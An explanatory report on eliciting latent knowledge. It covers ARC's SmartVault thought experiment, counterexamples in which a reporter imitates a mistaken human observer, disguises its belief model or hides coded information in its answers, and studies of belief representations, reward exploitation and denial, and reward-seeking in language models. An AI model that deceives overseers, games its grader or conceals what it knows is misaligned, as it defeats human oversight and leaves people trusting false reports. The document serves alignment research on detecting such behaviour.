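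This reporter does contain some arguments about the diamond itself, so training has forced it to learn part of a translation. Christiano and colleagues find that encouraging. If better penalties forced the best reporter to use direct translation along with its shortcuts, people might be able to separate the two and keep only the translation. Christiano and colleagues give this less than an even chance of working.

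Some contest entrants tried to limit which activations (the numbers inside the running predictor) a reporter could read. A fixed set may not contain the answer, because a predictor that stores a list of claims could put "the diamond is gone" anywhere on the list. If simulation needs far fewer activations than translation, almost any random set large enough for a translator will also be large enough for a simulator. Both objections depend on how the predictor stores information, and neither requires the belief model to resemble the world.

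### Checks across many cases

People can also compare a reporter's answers across situations. If two videos and action sequences are nearly identical, but the reporter mentions tampering only where a person could see it, its answers are suspicious. A simulator that combines the predictor's videos with the observer's expectations also produces strange correlations, which are suspicious too. Penalizing such patterns would force a bad reporter to keep its answers consistent across situations it may not be able to predict.

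Christiano and colleagues compare this to a result in complexity theory about provers who can't communicate. Each prover must give answers consistent with the other's without knowing what questions the other received. A coordinated lie can then be extremely hard to compute, and honesty may become the easiest way to pass the check.

The counterexample is a simulator that edits its own answers. It starts with the observer's beliefs, finds pairs of events that would show a suspicious correlation, and adjusts its answers to offset it. In the earlier example of harmless-looking actions that corrupt the camera, a plain simulator made tampering and a successful defence look mutually exclusive. The edited one reports both together more often. It may even look more consistent than the direct translator, because it can overcorrect and produce the opposite correlation.

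To adjust in the right direction, the simulator must determine whether the observer's expectations are too high or too low. Running the predictor on many inputs would reveal this, but would take too much computation. Christiano and colleagues therefore add an intermediate model that is better than the human's and much smaller than the predictor's. In their illustration, the human net has size N, the intermediate model 2N, and the predictor's net 10¹²N. If computation is proportional to size, a thousand runs of the intermediate model take one five-hundred-millionth of the computation of a single run of the predictor.

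The intermediate model has to share some structure with the world that the observer's beliefs lack, namely the link between the harmless-looking actions and a good video, though it doesn't have to explain the link. A tester who scored the whole reporter by its resemblance to the vault could therefore rate it above a plain simulator, even though the reporter uses the link only to make a false story more convincing.

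Christiano and colleagues suspect that some strategy of this kind always exists, since otherwise the checks alone would be enough to determine the truth. They call their argument "very far from watertight" and think there may be a consistency check that gives direct translation a large computational advantage. The counterexample also assumes that a suitable intermediate model exists.

### Matching the structures directly

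An older proposal for dealing with ontology mismatch comes closer to a structural test. It uses bisimulation, a relation between two systems in which each step of one has a matching step in the other. It selects the translation from the AI's states to the human's that makes the two models behave most alike over time. Christiano and colleagues reply in a footnote that if someone has tampered with the sensors so that state X looks like state Y, translating X as Y scores better on this objective, because Y behaves exactly as the human expects.

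Suppose a thief has taken the diamond and set the camera to play a loop that will never fail. The observer knows that cameras can loop, but expects a loop to break down with a probability of 10% per hour. Given the true translation, "gone, looping", the observer's net assigns a probability of 0.9²⁴, or about 8%, to an unbroken picture for the next 24 hours. Given the false translation, "there, normal", the probability is close to 100% if the observer expects a safe diamond to stay put and a normal camera to keep working. The picture doesn't break, so the false translation matches what happens much better.

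This is a more serious problem for structural tests than a bad reporter whose only advantage is that it takes little compute. The false translation scores better because the thief made the fake behave like the real thing, which makes the false translation's structure fit better. An observer who knew about perfect loops would expect the same video under both translations, and the objective would not favor the true one.

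Sam Marks, a contest entrant, looked for a structural difference in how answers change between similar situations. In his example, a robber puts a screen in front of the camera, taking one second on the first attempt and halving the time with each further attempt. By the tenth attempt it takes about two milliseconds, and the screen goes up between two frames of the video. The direct translator gives almost the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, but the human simulator suddenly changes from "stolen" to "safe". A penalty on sudden changes should therefore favour the translator.

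As with the fake wall in the Game of Life, a tester would first have to know which of the predictor's states are close together. The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a predictor that describes the world in sentences. Inserting "not" into a sentence barely changes the text but greatly changes the world it describes, so an honest translation would have to change greatly too. The counterexample breaks the link between distances in the predictor and distances in the world, and it works whether or not the observer's beliefs are accurate.

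### Rewarding informative answers

A human simulator gives the same answer in two worlds that look the same on video, so another option is to reward reporters whose answers respond to the predictor's hidden states. The bad reporter then computes which scenarios the observer would consider possible given the video, and picks one by using the hidden states as random numbers.

This reporter's answers depend arbitrarily on facts the observer can't see. For example, moving a stolen diamond from one bag to another might change the answer from "safe" to "stolen". The belief model keeps the answers consistent with each other, so they never describe a diamond as both stolen and still on the pedestal. Because of this overlap, even arbitrary answers describe a plausible state of the vault.

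Many entrants tried to prevent this by requiring the answers to help a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's activations. A reporter could still pass information in code through its choice of words or its answers to questions that nobody can check. Twenty unconstrained yes-or-no answers could carry 20 bits. Entrants proposed blocking the simplest codes by removing differences in wording and requiring answers to be consistent with each other. The bad reporter would then need details it could vary without contradicting anything else, and an efficient way to hide information in them. The Alignment Research Center considered it a substantive extra assumption that the reporter would have both, and awarded prizes to proposals that forced the breaker to make that assumption.

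### Looking for the belief model

If human simulators contain a model of the observer, perhaps people could detect it. Entrants proposed training a separate model to predict human behaviour and comparing the reporter with it. One could look for similar structure, measure how much the reporter would have to change before it predicted people well, or test whether the reporter's activations help another model predict people. The separate model has to do something other than give good reports, such as predict the answers people give when they are unsure.

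The overlap could make such tests reject honest reporters. A translator for a well-informed observer fills in the same human concepts as a model that predicts that observer, so their internal states could be quite similar. The Alignment Research Center's counterexample shows the opposite error, in which a human simulator could pass.

That counterexample uses obfuscation, rewriting a program so that it gives the same outputs but its workings are unintelligible. Many researchers find it plausible that a very strong form, indistinguishability obfuscation, is possible. An obfuscated simulator would be practically useless except for running it, and adapting it to predict people could be harder than training a new model. A weaker disguise could defeat each of the contest proposals. Disguising a simulator makes it more complex, but it can still be simpler than a direct translator if translation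 is complex enough.

In this counterexample, the simulator hides its model of the human's beliefs rather than relying on that model's resemblance to the world. Failing to find a belief model in a reporter is therefore weak evidence that the reporter is direct, especially if training penalised visible belief models. A test that required recognisable world-like states would reject the disguised simulator but could accept an undisguised one. Applying both tests would make it harder for a bad reporter to pass, but would also require an honest reporter to have states that resemble the world without resembling an accurate observer's beliefs about it.

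### Would a mind-blind reporter still know the world?

Calvin McCarter's contest entry, which received an honourable mention, tried to make the reporter "mind-blind", or unable to model what people believe. McCarter proposed training a separate human simulator to predict how a person would answer and explain the answer. The reporter is then trained to answer questions correctly while preventing a detector from predicting the simulator's activations from the reporter's. McCarter expected a running simulation to be hard to hide, even if the reporter's answers and weights gave no sign of it, but had not fully checked the proposal against the known counterexamples.

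The two training goals conflict because facts and beliefs usually agree. In the vault where the camera loops 1% of the time, a detector that always guesses "the observer thinks the diamond is safe" is right 90.1% of the time. If it can read the diamond's location from an honest reporter's activations, it is right 99.9% of the time. The reporter would therefore be penalized for encoding the diamond's location, even though it has no model of the observer.

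The conflict is worse in ARC's training set because the observer is always right, so any activation that determines the answer also reveals the observer's belief. A strong enough penalty on information about that belief would prevent the reporter from reporting where the diamond is. The predictor would still represent the diamond's location, since the penalty applies only to the reporter.

A penalty could target only what a belief model adds to the facts. For instance, the detector could receive the diamond's true location in advance, and the reporter would be penalized only for helping it predict the rest. If the observer is always right, the true location already reveals where the observer believes the diamond is. The penalty would then no longer punish honest reporters, but it wouldn't remove the simulator's final belief either.

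The steps that lead to a belief are a better target. A detailed simulator might have states for what the observer notices, what surprises them, and which explanations they consider. A translator answering questions about diamonds doesn't need these states, so removing them should barely affect its answers. McCarter's detector might detect them, because it checks for the simulator's activations and not just its answers. But it could still miss a disguised simulator, or a simple one that only checks whether a diamond is visible on the screen.

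Mind-blindness would also remove some legitimate knowledge. People might want to ask whether a guard believes the diamond is safe, and an honest answer requires a model of the guard's beliefs. A reporter that answers only questions about objects could work without such a model, though it may need one to explain why a door was left open if the cause was a guard's mistaken belief.

### Compression and mixed reporters

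Another group of proposals is meant to discard the information a simulator needs. A compressor reduces the predictor's state to a short summary with enough information to answer a set of questions but not to reconstruct the video. Penalising the summary's length should leave little room for anything except the answers.

The counterexample moves the human simulator into the compressor. The compressor works out how likely the observer would consider each combination of answers, and gives the likelier combinations shorter codes. The relations among the observer's beliefs help because they show which answers go together. The summary contains only the encoded answers and reproduces the observer's errors.

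The looping-camera vault shows why the observer's answers may be easier to compress than the true ones. Suppose the questions are whether the diamond is there and whether the camera is looping. If the camera loops in 1% of cases, an ideal code for the true answers needs about 0.55 bits per case on average. The observer always says the camera is normal, so an ideal code for the observer's answers needs only about 0.47 bits. If training includes only cases where the observer is right, the two sets of answers are identical, so their codes are the same length.

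The Alignment Research Center awarded prizes for proposals of this kind because it wasn't clear that the bad compressor could run fast enough. The simplest version would have to list every possible world. Faster approximations may exist, but assuming they do is another pessimistic step. The Center expects the best compressor in practice to use something like direct translation in some places and something more like human imitation in others.

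Mixtures also arise when people train successive reporters for increasingly powerful predictors. Direct translation may be the simplest method for the earliest predictor. If each new predictor differs only slightly from the one before, updating the translator might take a smaller change than replacing it with a simulator. The penalty therefore applies to the difference between successive reporters rather than the size of each one. The Alignment Research Center relates this to a common hope among machine-learning researchers that a system that is honest early in training will stay honest because doing so takes only small updates.

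Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each update to the translator takes 10 bits and a human simulator takes 1,000. Updating the translator takes fewer bits every time, even over thousands of small updates, because each choice is between 10 bits and 1,000. Then the predictor starts to model the world in a second way, such as with objects in addition to cells. Its outputs change only slightly at first, because the new method has little weight. But a translator for the new method needs a whole new dictionary, which might take 5,000 bits. Keeping the old translator and adding a simulator for whatever the new method represents now takes fewer bits.

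The resulting reporter either translates a piece of information or simulates the observer, depending on how the predictor stores that information. As the predictor relies more on the new method, a growing share of the answers may come from the simulator. People might not notice the change, because in ordinary cases both parts describe the same vault and their answers agree. After a theft, the translated answer might be that a thief has the diamond, while the simulated answer is that it is on the pedestal. A consistency check could catch this if the questions happened to involve both parts.

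The Center considers it possible that the predictor would learn to translate between its old and new methods, which would let the reporter stay direct using fewer resources. But it replies that a predictor might improve faster by using the same resources on the new method. The counterexample therefore requires both a sudden change in how the predictor works and no useful translation between the two methods.

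### How pessimistic are the counterexamples?

ARC asked contest entrants to handle a situation in which all its pessimistic assumptions hold at once, or to show that some of them conflict. In that situation, translation can require an arbitrarily large amount of computation, while inference in the human net stays easy. The predictor is enormous but has a short description, and it can sometimes compute what the human will believe before it computes the truth.

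Some of these assumptions may be hard to combine. A few physical laws are simple to describe, but a predictor also needs a description of how the world starts out, including the people in it and their complicated minds. Christiano and colleagues point out that this could make even a physics-based predictor complex to describe. They doubt that this makes the penalty on reporters that work with many predictors succeed, but say the question isn't completely settled.

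Despite the counterexamples to their methods, Christiano and his co-authors grew more optimistic. They first thought the core problem was finding any loss that favours the direct translator. By the end of 2021, they thought several of their methods could deal with the simplest version of the human simulator, and it was no longer clear to them that there was a fundamental obstacle. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%.

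Later work under the ELK name doesn't always address this problem. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to describe a secret word without stating it, then tried to recover the word. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt. This tests whether people can extract hidden information, but there is no mistaken observer for the model to simulate, so success wouldn't show that a method favours direct translation.

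If they had to use a powerful system with little preparation, Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and treat an action as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. Human simulators tend to err by giving the answer an observer would give, so even a lone warning deserves attention if no observer would have given it. This stops working if training rewards reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with each other. Choosing the reporters that agree with the majority would be worse, because it would discard the direct translator if most of the reporters were human simulators.

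## What has been measured in trained networks?

Nobody has built the SmartVault, but researchers have looked inside language models for representations of what is true and of what somebody believes. They usually use short stories in which a character misses something the reader knows. Because the truth and the character's belief differ in these stories, they can help show whether a network represents the two in separate internal states or in shared ones.

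### Probing for truth and belief

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories such as one about Noor, a barista who fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker then replaces the oat milk with almond milk, which Noor sees in one version of the story but not in the other. The researchers added a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" after each version, gave the text to the language model Mistral-7B-Instruct, and recorded its activations at the last word.

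They then trained linear probes, which use a weighted sum of activations to predict a label:

P(label is "yes") = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, w and b are numbers that training adjusts, and σ converts the sum into a probability. One set of probes predicted whether the statement was true in the story, and another predicted whether the character would believe it. Each probe used the activations of a single attention head, a component that moves information between words.

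A probe on the best head for truth was 97.8% accurate, and a probe on the best head for the character's belief was 78.3% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. The ten best heads for truth were in layers 13 to 15, and the ten best for belief were all in layer 10. But some heads contained information about both. A probe on one head picked the right combination of truth and belief out of four possibilities 79% of the time.

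These scores are informative because each story came in both versions, so the character's belief matched the truth in half the cases. A perfect detector of truth would score only 50% on belief. If every character had seen the swap, it would have scored 100% on both truth and belief.

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether these states affect the model's answers by pushing the activations in a chosen direction. Without any push, Mistral answered only 33% of questions about mistaken characters correctly, usually giving the truth instead of what the character believed. Pushing towards "the character believes this" didn't help (30%), and neither did a push in a random direction (33%). Pushing towards "the character believes this and it is false" raised the score to 66%, but lowered the score on questions about characters who were right, from 95% to 85%.

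In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, the same kind of push raised the score for mistaken characters from 47% to 74% and lowered the other score from 73% to 63%. The share of stories that the model answered correctly in both versions rose only from 37% to 38%, so the push may mostly have made the model more inclined to attribute mistakes to characters.

*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports similar probe results for LLaVA-Next-Video, which takes video as input. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Bortoletto and colleagues extended the work to several families of language models and found that representations of other people's beliefs were more sensitive to prompt wording than representations of the truth were.

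### Shared values and separate selectors

A successful probe shows that activations contain some information, but not how the network uses it. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces the steps by which Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers questions about characters. In the paper's stories, two characters each fill a container, for example one with beer and the other with coffee. The model must then say what one of them believes a container holds.

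Prakash and colleagues found that the model gives each character, container and drink a tag for its order of appearance. It stores the character's and container's tags together with the drink's tag. When a question mentions a character and a container, the model uses their tags to find the drink's tag, then uses the drink's tag to fetch the word for the drink. The paper calls these two steps lookbacks. This is a bit like looking up a book's shelf number in a catalogue and then fetching the book.

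To check this, they ran the model on two stories with different drinks and copied activations at the final word from one run into the other. In the original story, the correct answer was "coffee", the second drink mentioned. In the other story, it was "tea", the first drink mentioned. Copying activations from layers after 56 into the original story's run changed the answer to "tea" in all 80 test cases. Copying them from layers 34 to 52 changed it to "beer", the first drink in the original story. So the activations in those middle layers referred to a drink by its position and did not yet contain the word.

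If the story adds that one character can see what the other does, a further lookback makes the observed character's information available to the observer. On this account, the model has one record of the story and several ways of reaching its parts, rather than a separate copy of the scene for each character. However, the characters in these stories are either right about what a container holds or don't know. Prakash and colleagues also tested the mechanism on the dataset that Zhu and colleagues used, which includes mistaken characters.

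Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied mistaken beliefs with texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They looked for a small set of directions in activation space that controls the model's answer, meaning that copying only that part of the activations from another run changes the colour the model gives. In versions of Qwen, Mistral and OLMo-2 with 7 or 14 billion weights, the directions they found using questions about Anna's belief also controlled answers about reality, with 87% to 95% of the full effect. Steele and colleagues call this shared part a value slot.

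The models distinguish belief from reality in a different place, at the end of the question. Steele and colleagues took another set of directions, which they call a router, from a text in which someone held a belief about a different object and colour. They copied it into a question that the model would normally answer with the real colour. The model then answered with the colour Anna believed the object to be, and never with the colour in the other text. A similar router for reality had the opposite effect. Each router worked in all test cases, and using the wrong one produced at most 28% of the effect. When the researchers removed the belief router from OLMo-2, the model's accuracy on questions about beliefs fell from 96% to zero.

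This is evidence for the view that directness depends on how a network produces an answer. If a reporter worked like these models, a tester who traced its answers back to the value slot would find the same internal states behind direct and indirect answers, which would differ only in what selects the value. A probe could easily suggest that the states themselves differ. In one Qwen model, a probe at the colour word classified with perfect accuracy whether the colour came from the clause about belief or the one about reality, although the slot that controlled the answer did not encode this difference.

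The texts are far simpler than what a human simulator would need to handle, because most state both the truth and the belief. In others, the model has to work out a character's belief from what that character saw. For example, Carol sees Anna paint the cup blue but doesn't see Ben paint it red. Changing which painter Carol saw changed the model's answer about her belief in about 99% of cases, and the model used much of the same slot for these inferred beliefs as for stated ones. Steele and colleagues haven't located the part of the network that makes the inference, which is the part most relevant to detecting a human simulator.

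Steele and Wen (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, report the same arrangement, a shared slot and a router, for memories, hypothetical situations and paintings, such as a portrait showing a flower as purple when it is red in reality. *Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI system for finding mechanisms in networks, reports separate components in the much smaller Pythia-1B. One attention head adds beliefs that the text attributes to someone, and three others correct for personal beliefs so that the model keeps to what it has learned about the world.

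### The beliefs of an ideal observer

A predictor also needs something like beliefs of its own, because it rarely has enough information to be certain what is happening. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, represent the beliefs of an ideal observer. This observer knows the rules of the process that generates the data but has to infer the process's current state.

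The paper's simplest example is a machine that prints a 0, then a 1, then a 0 or 1 at random, and repeats. It has three states, "fixed 0", "fixed 1" and "random", named for the digit it will print next. An observer who starts watching at an unknown point gives each state a probability of 1/3. If the observer then sees a 1, the machine can't have been in the "fixed 0" state. It always prints a 1 in the "fixed 1" state but only half the time in the "random" state, so "fixed 1" is twice as likely. The machine has now moved on one step, so the observer gives a probability of 2/3 to "random" and 1/3 to "fixed 0".

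Repeating this calculation gives every belief the observer can have:

| Digits seen, in order | P(about to print fixed 0) | P(about to print fixed 1) | P(about to print random digit) | P(next digit is 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
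| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The machine has three states, but the observer has seven possible beliefs about which state it is in. If we draw the beliefs as points in a triangle, the three corners represent certainty about each state, and the other four points represent uncertainty, which has no counterpart in the machine. All seven follow from the machine's rules and Bayes' rule. After at most three digits the observer knows the state, and from then on the beliefs follow the machine's three-step cycle.

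Another process, Mess3, also has only three states, but the observer's possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict Mess3's output and looked for a linear map from the network's 64 activations to the ideal beliefs. The map reproduced the fractal closely, whereas a network that represented only the three states would have given three points. The pattern disappeared when the researchers shuffled the beliefs so that these no longer matched the inputs.

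A third process prints two random bits, then a bit that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Its observer has 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. Distances between the network's internal states closely matched distances between the ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but matched distances between next-bit predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore kept distinctions that would matter only for later predictions. The full pattern appeared only when the researchers combined all the layers, so a structural test of a single layer would have missed it.

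A network can predict well without arranging its states this way. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that solves the two-bit process perfectly without a linear representation of the beliefs. Training did produce one in these small networks, but that is an experimental finding and doesn't follow from their accuracy.

For the SmartVault, these results mostly concern the predictor. The ideal observer sees everything the network sees and knows the correct rules, so its beliefs correspond to the predictor's own inferences, z, rather than to the beliefs B(x) of a person who sees less and may have the rules wrong. The results still affect what a structural test should look for, because even a direct translator would read from states arranged like well-informed beliefs about the vault, and those beliefs can have a different pattern from the vault itself.

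*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) describes how attention could carry out a restricted form of belief updating, a step that Shai and colleagues had not tested. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) argues that large models would benefit greatly from splitting their model of the world into parts. Splitting can greatly reduce how many numbers a model has to represent. For example, a full set of beliefs about ten yes-or-no facts takes 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 numbers, but if the facts are independent, ten are enough.

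*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) applies this to two agents that respond to each other. It proves that if beliefs about the two agents start out uncorrelated, they stay uncorrelated as evidence comes in, so a network can store them separately without losing information. Transformers trained on such exchanges developed separable linear representations of the two agents. If we treat the vault and the observer as the two agents, the theorem gives some reason to expect separate states for them, provided they affect each other only through signals the network also sees. The theorem wouldn't apply if the observer had visited the vault beforehand, because the observer's beliefs would start out correlated with the vault's contents.

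Shai and colleagues trained each network on a single process. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead tested six existing language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on strings of letters from 40 hidden processes. The models had not been trained on these processes and had only the 20,000 letters in the prompt to learn from. Linear probes recovered the ideal observer's beliefs with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers replaced the represented belief with a different one, the models' predictions moved towards what the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief had no such effect.

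Balcells and colleagues also found a case in which probes can't show which of two things the model represents. In Mess3, an observer's beliefs and the probabilities of the next letter are linear functions of each other, so a linear probe that recovers one will recover the other equally well. They could separate the two only by using other processes, in which different beliefs give the same prediction.

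### When similarity scores mislead

If the observer is right in every test case, truth and belief pose the same problem as beliefs and predictions in Mess3. In their 2024 workshop paper *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment using Representational Similarity Analyses can be Problematic*, Marin Dujmović and colleagues raised a similar concern about representational similarity analysis (RSA), the method that compares tables of distances. Two systems can get a high score while responding to different features if those features are correlated in the test data.

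Suppose a tester compares the human simulator's states with the diamond's location in 100 situations from the vault with the looping camera, 50 with the diamond there and 50 with it gone. If the camera works in all 100, the RSA score is a perfect 1. If it is looping in one of the thefts, the score is 0.96, and if it is looping in ten, the score is 0.64. The direct translator scores 1 every time. With only a few contrast cases in the test set, the tester could easily mistake 0.96 for a good match with a little noise.

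*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) found that distances between a network's internal states correlated strongly with distances between the inputs, especially in early layers. Different networks therefore looked alike partly because they had received the same data. The paper proposes subtracting the part of each network's distances that distances between the inputs can explain.

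In the vault, the input would be what the screen shows. Subtracting the screen's effect would remove all of the simulator's distances, because the simulator's states depend only on the screen. Some of the translator's distances would remain in the test sets with looping cameras. If the camera always worked, nothing would remain for either reporter, since the screen would always reveal the diamond's location. The correction can give contrast cases more weight, but it can't replace them.

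Some features also affect the scores more than others. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, argue that networks' representations favour features that are easier to compute, so two systems can score as very similar when they share only some features. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) identifies symmetries in the test items as another source of misleading scores. A high overall score is weak evidence about any particular variable, such as the diamond's location, especially if that variable accounts for little of the variation in the network's states.

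### Aligning a network with any algorithm

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. They map the algorithm's variables to parts of the network's activations and change both in corresponding ways. If the network's output keeps matching the algorithm's, they conclude that the network carries it out. The result depends on which maps they allow. This resembles Newman's objection that any set of things has any structure if any relation counts.

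*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved a version of this objection for neural networks. Under fairly weak assumptions, if the maps can be arbitrarily complicated, they can perfectly match any network to any algorithm that gives the same outputs. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. The activations then contain enough information to work out any variable in the algorithm, and a flexible map can compute that variable itself.

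Sutter and colleagues also tried this on untrained language models with random weights. The task was to identify who receives something in a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to…" With flexible maps, the untrained models matched an algorithm for the task in 100% of the tests. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match. The complexity of the map is therefore somewhat informative, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

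If the test set contains no contrast cases, a flexible enough map could make a human simulator appear to follow the steps of direct translation. The theorem does not apply to linear maps, but using only linear maps assumes that the network stores the relevant information linearly. Steele and colleagues used linear maps so that the theorem would not apply. They also checked that removing a router damaged the model's ordinary answers.

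### Implanted errors

Other researchers train models to give wrong answers and then try to recover the right ones. In the standard early example, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and Belrose (2023) trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. Linear probes on the models' activations could often recover the correct answer even when the output was wrong.

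This showed that a model's output can be wrong while its activations still contain the right answer, but an implanted error is much simpler than a model of an observer. A network could add two numbers correctly and then alter the sum whenever it detects Bob's name, without representing what Bob can see or how he reasons. An observer's mistakes are also connected, and can all change when the observer notices, for example, that a picture is fake. A probe that recovers the right answer despite a fixed alteration might still pick up such a connected set of beliefs instead of the truth.

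In a later, harder test, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact, such as that the user is female, while denying that they know it. Writing the beginning of a model's reply and letting the model complete it was the most effective way to reveal such facts, and worked better overall than methods that read internal states. As in the earlier secret-word experiment, the models did not have to simulate an observer with a false belief.

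Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, came closer to testing a reporter. They used a version of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had trained to exploit made-up flaws in its reward system, for instance by mentioning countries' populations where they were irrelevant, and to deny doing so. They trained an additional set of weights, switched on after the model answers, to review the answer using the model's internal states. This reviewer classified 96% of answers correctly, compared with 72.2% for an ordinary Llama-3.3-70B given only the text.

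The difference suggests that the reviewer draws on knowledge that the text alone doesn't reveal, especially since some of its reviews named the made-up flaw. The result held when Dietz and colleagues left out training topics related to exploiting rewards. But the training reviews came from another AI system that had information unavailable to an ordinary reader. The added weights may have learned to report what the model did or to predict what a well-informed reviewer would write, and the accuracy figures don't distinguish the two.

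### Making two targets come apart

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs, raises a similar ambiguity. A model that behaves well may be doing what its users want or what its grader rewards, and in most of training these are the same. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader rewarded.

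This technique is useful because the researchers choose the disagreement, so they don't need to discover a hidden truth first. Researchers could similarly teach a reporter that its labellers hold a particular false belief, such as that a green light always means the camera is working, and check whether its answers about the camera change. If the answers changed, that would be good evidence that they depend on the labellers' beliefs. But Højmark and colleagues compared what different people want, and they measured the models' choices. They did not compare a fact with a belief about it or measure the structure of the models' internal states.

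*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* also makes the evaluator's weaknesses explicit. In one experiment, a model checked simple sums, and each prompt included a label stating how willing the evaluator was to reward agreement with wrong answers. When the label described a perfectly strict evaluator, which the model had never seen in training, it accepted wrong sums 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% without such labels. The improvement varied a lot, and the model learned to respond strongly to the label in six of nine training runs. The experiment measured only the model's answers, and the model might still be predicting what a strict evaluator would reward.

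### The missing comparison

None of these studies trains a reporter on labels from an observer who is always right during training, and then compares the reporter's internal states with both the world and the observer's beliefs when the observer is wrong. They also don't test observers whose concepts differ from the network's, as in the Game of Life.

The hidden processes that Shai and colleagues used would be a good place to start. Researchers could give a network every symbol and an imagined observer only some of them, or give the observer slightly wrong rules, and then calculate both sets of beliefs exactly. They could train a reporter only on cases where both sets give the same answers, then check which set the reporter's internal states resemble when the answers differ.

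## Can interventions, explanations or learning history restore a sharp distinction?

A human simulator works out its answer from x, the part of the predictor's picture that the observer would see. If x stays the same, so does the answer, however much the rest of the picture changes. A tester can therefore look for two predictor states, z₁ and z₂, that would look the same to the observer but differ in the fact in question:

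x₁ = x₂, but q(T(z₁)) ≠ q(T(z₂))

A direct translator answers differently in the two cases, and a human simulator can't.

The looping-camera vault provides such a pair, since the screen shows a diamond both when the diamond is safe and when it is gone and the camera is looping. Using this pair avoids having to decide how much resemblance is enough.

The same test can measure how much weight a reporter gives the predictor's probability when it blends that with the observer's. The observer's probability is the same in both cases, so if the predictor's probability has a weight of 0.7, the reporter's answer changes by 0.7 times the change in that probability. But the result applies only to the pair of cases tested. A reporter that translates some questions and simulates the observer for others could pass on one pair and fail on another.

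### What contrast cases require

The two cases have to differ in the predictor's picture as well as in the world. If a thief leaves no trace in anything the predictor receives, even a direct translator will answer that the diamond is safe. In *ELK Thought Dump*, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski discusses a similar case using the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. On that account, a person knows something only if they would not believe it if it were false. Suppose a predictor observes someone pushing the first domino in a row and predicts that the last one will fall. If someone held up the last domino and the predictor received no sign of it, the prediction would be the same. Read counterfactually, Nozick's condition therefore implies that the predictor never knew what pushing the first domino would do.

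Demski therefore prefers to ask how strongly the reporter's answers correlate with the facts. Demski also warns that a high correlation in training may not last once the system is in use, which is the problem with a human simulator.

The answer also has to change in the right direction, because the randomising reporter's answers vary too. This reporter uses the predictor's hidden states to pick among the possibilities the observer would consider. If the camera loops half the time and the observer knows it, the reporter answers "gone" about 5% of the time when the screen shows a diamond, because that is the probability the observer would assign. Its answers to a contrast pair will differ about 10% of the time, and half of those differences will be in the wrong direction.

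The chance that this reporter gets both answers in a pair right is 0.947 × 0.053, or about 5%. If the choices are independent, the chance that it gets every answer right over ten pairs is about 10⁻¹³. A tester who knows which case is which will catch this reporter almost at once, but a training method that rewards any variation won't rule it out.

Someone therefore has to know the truth in cases that would fool the observer. A trusted operator who tampers with the camera knows it, but a reporter that searches the observer's net thoroughly enough can pass any test the operator could devise. Passing shows that the reporter isn't simulating a careless observer, but it could still be simulating a better-informed one.

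Some contest entrants suggested using realistic simulations, in which a computer records what really happened. The Alignment Research Center replied that building a wide enough range of them is prohibitively difficult. A predictor trained only on simulations would probably do worse than one trained on the real world, and a reporter trained on both might translate directly only in the simulations. Progress in machine learning might make learned simulators possible, but people would then have to elicit the simulators' knowledge too.

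Contrast cases don't use structure, so they replace the structural test. They also require someone to know the right answer, whereas the structural test was attractive mainly because nobody had to.

### Changes with matching consequences

A tester could edit the predictor's state for the diamond and leave the predicted video alone, instead of looking for a second situation. But the tester would first have to know which state that is. Demski considered identifying such states by what happens when someone changes them. In a computer model of a hurricane, changing the air pressure at one place leads to changes like those that would follow in the real hurricane. On this account, which Demski calls counterfactual correspondence, a model corresponds to the world when changes to the model have consequences that match those of the same changes in the world.

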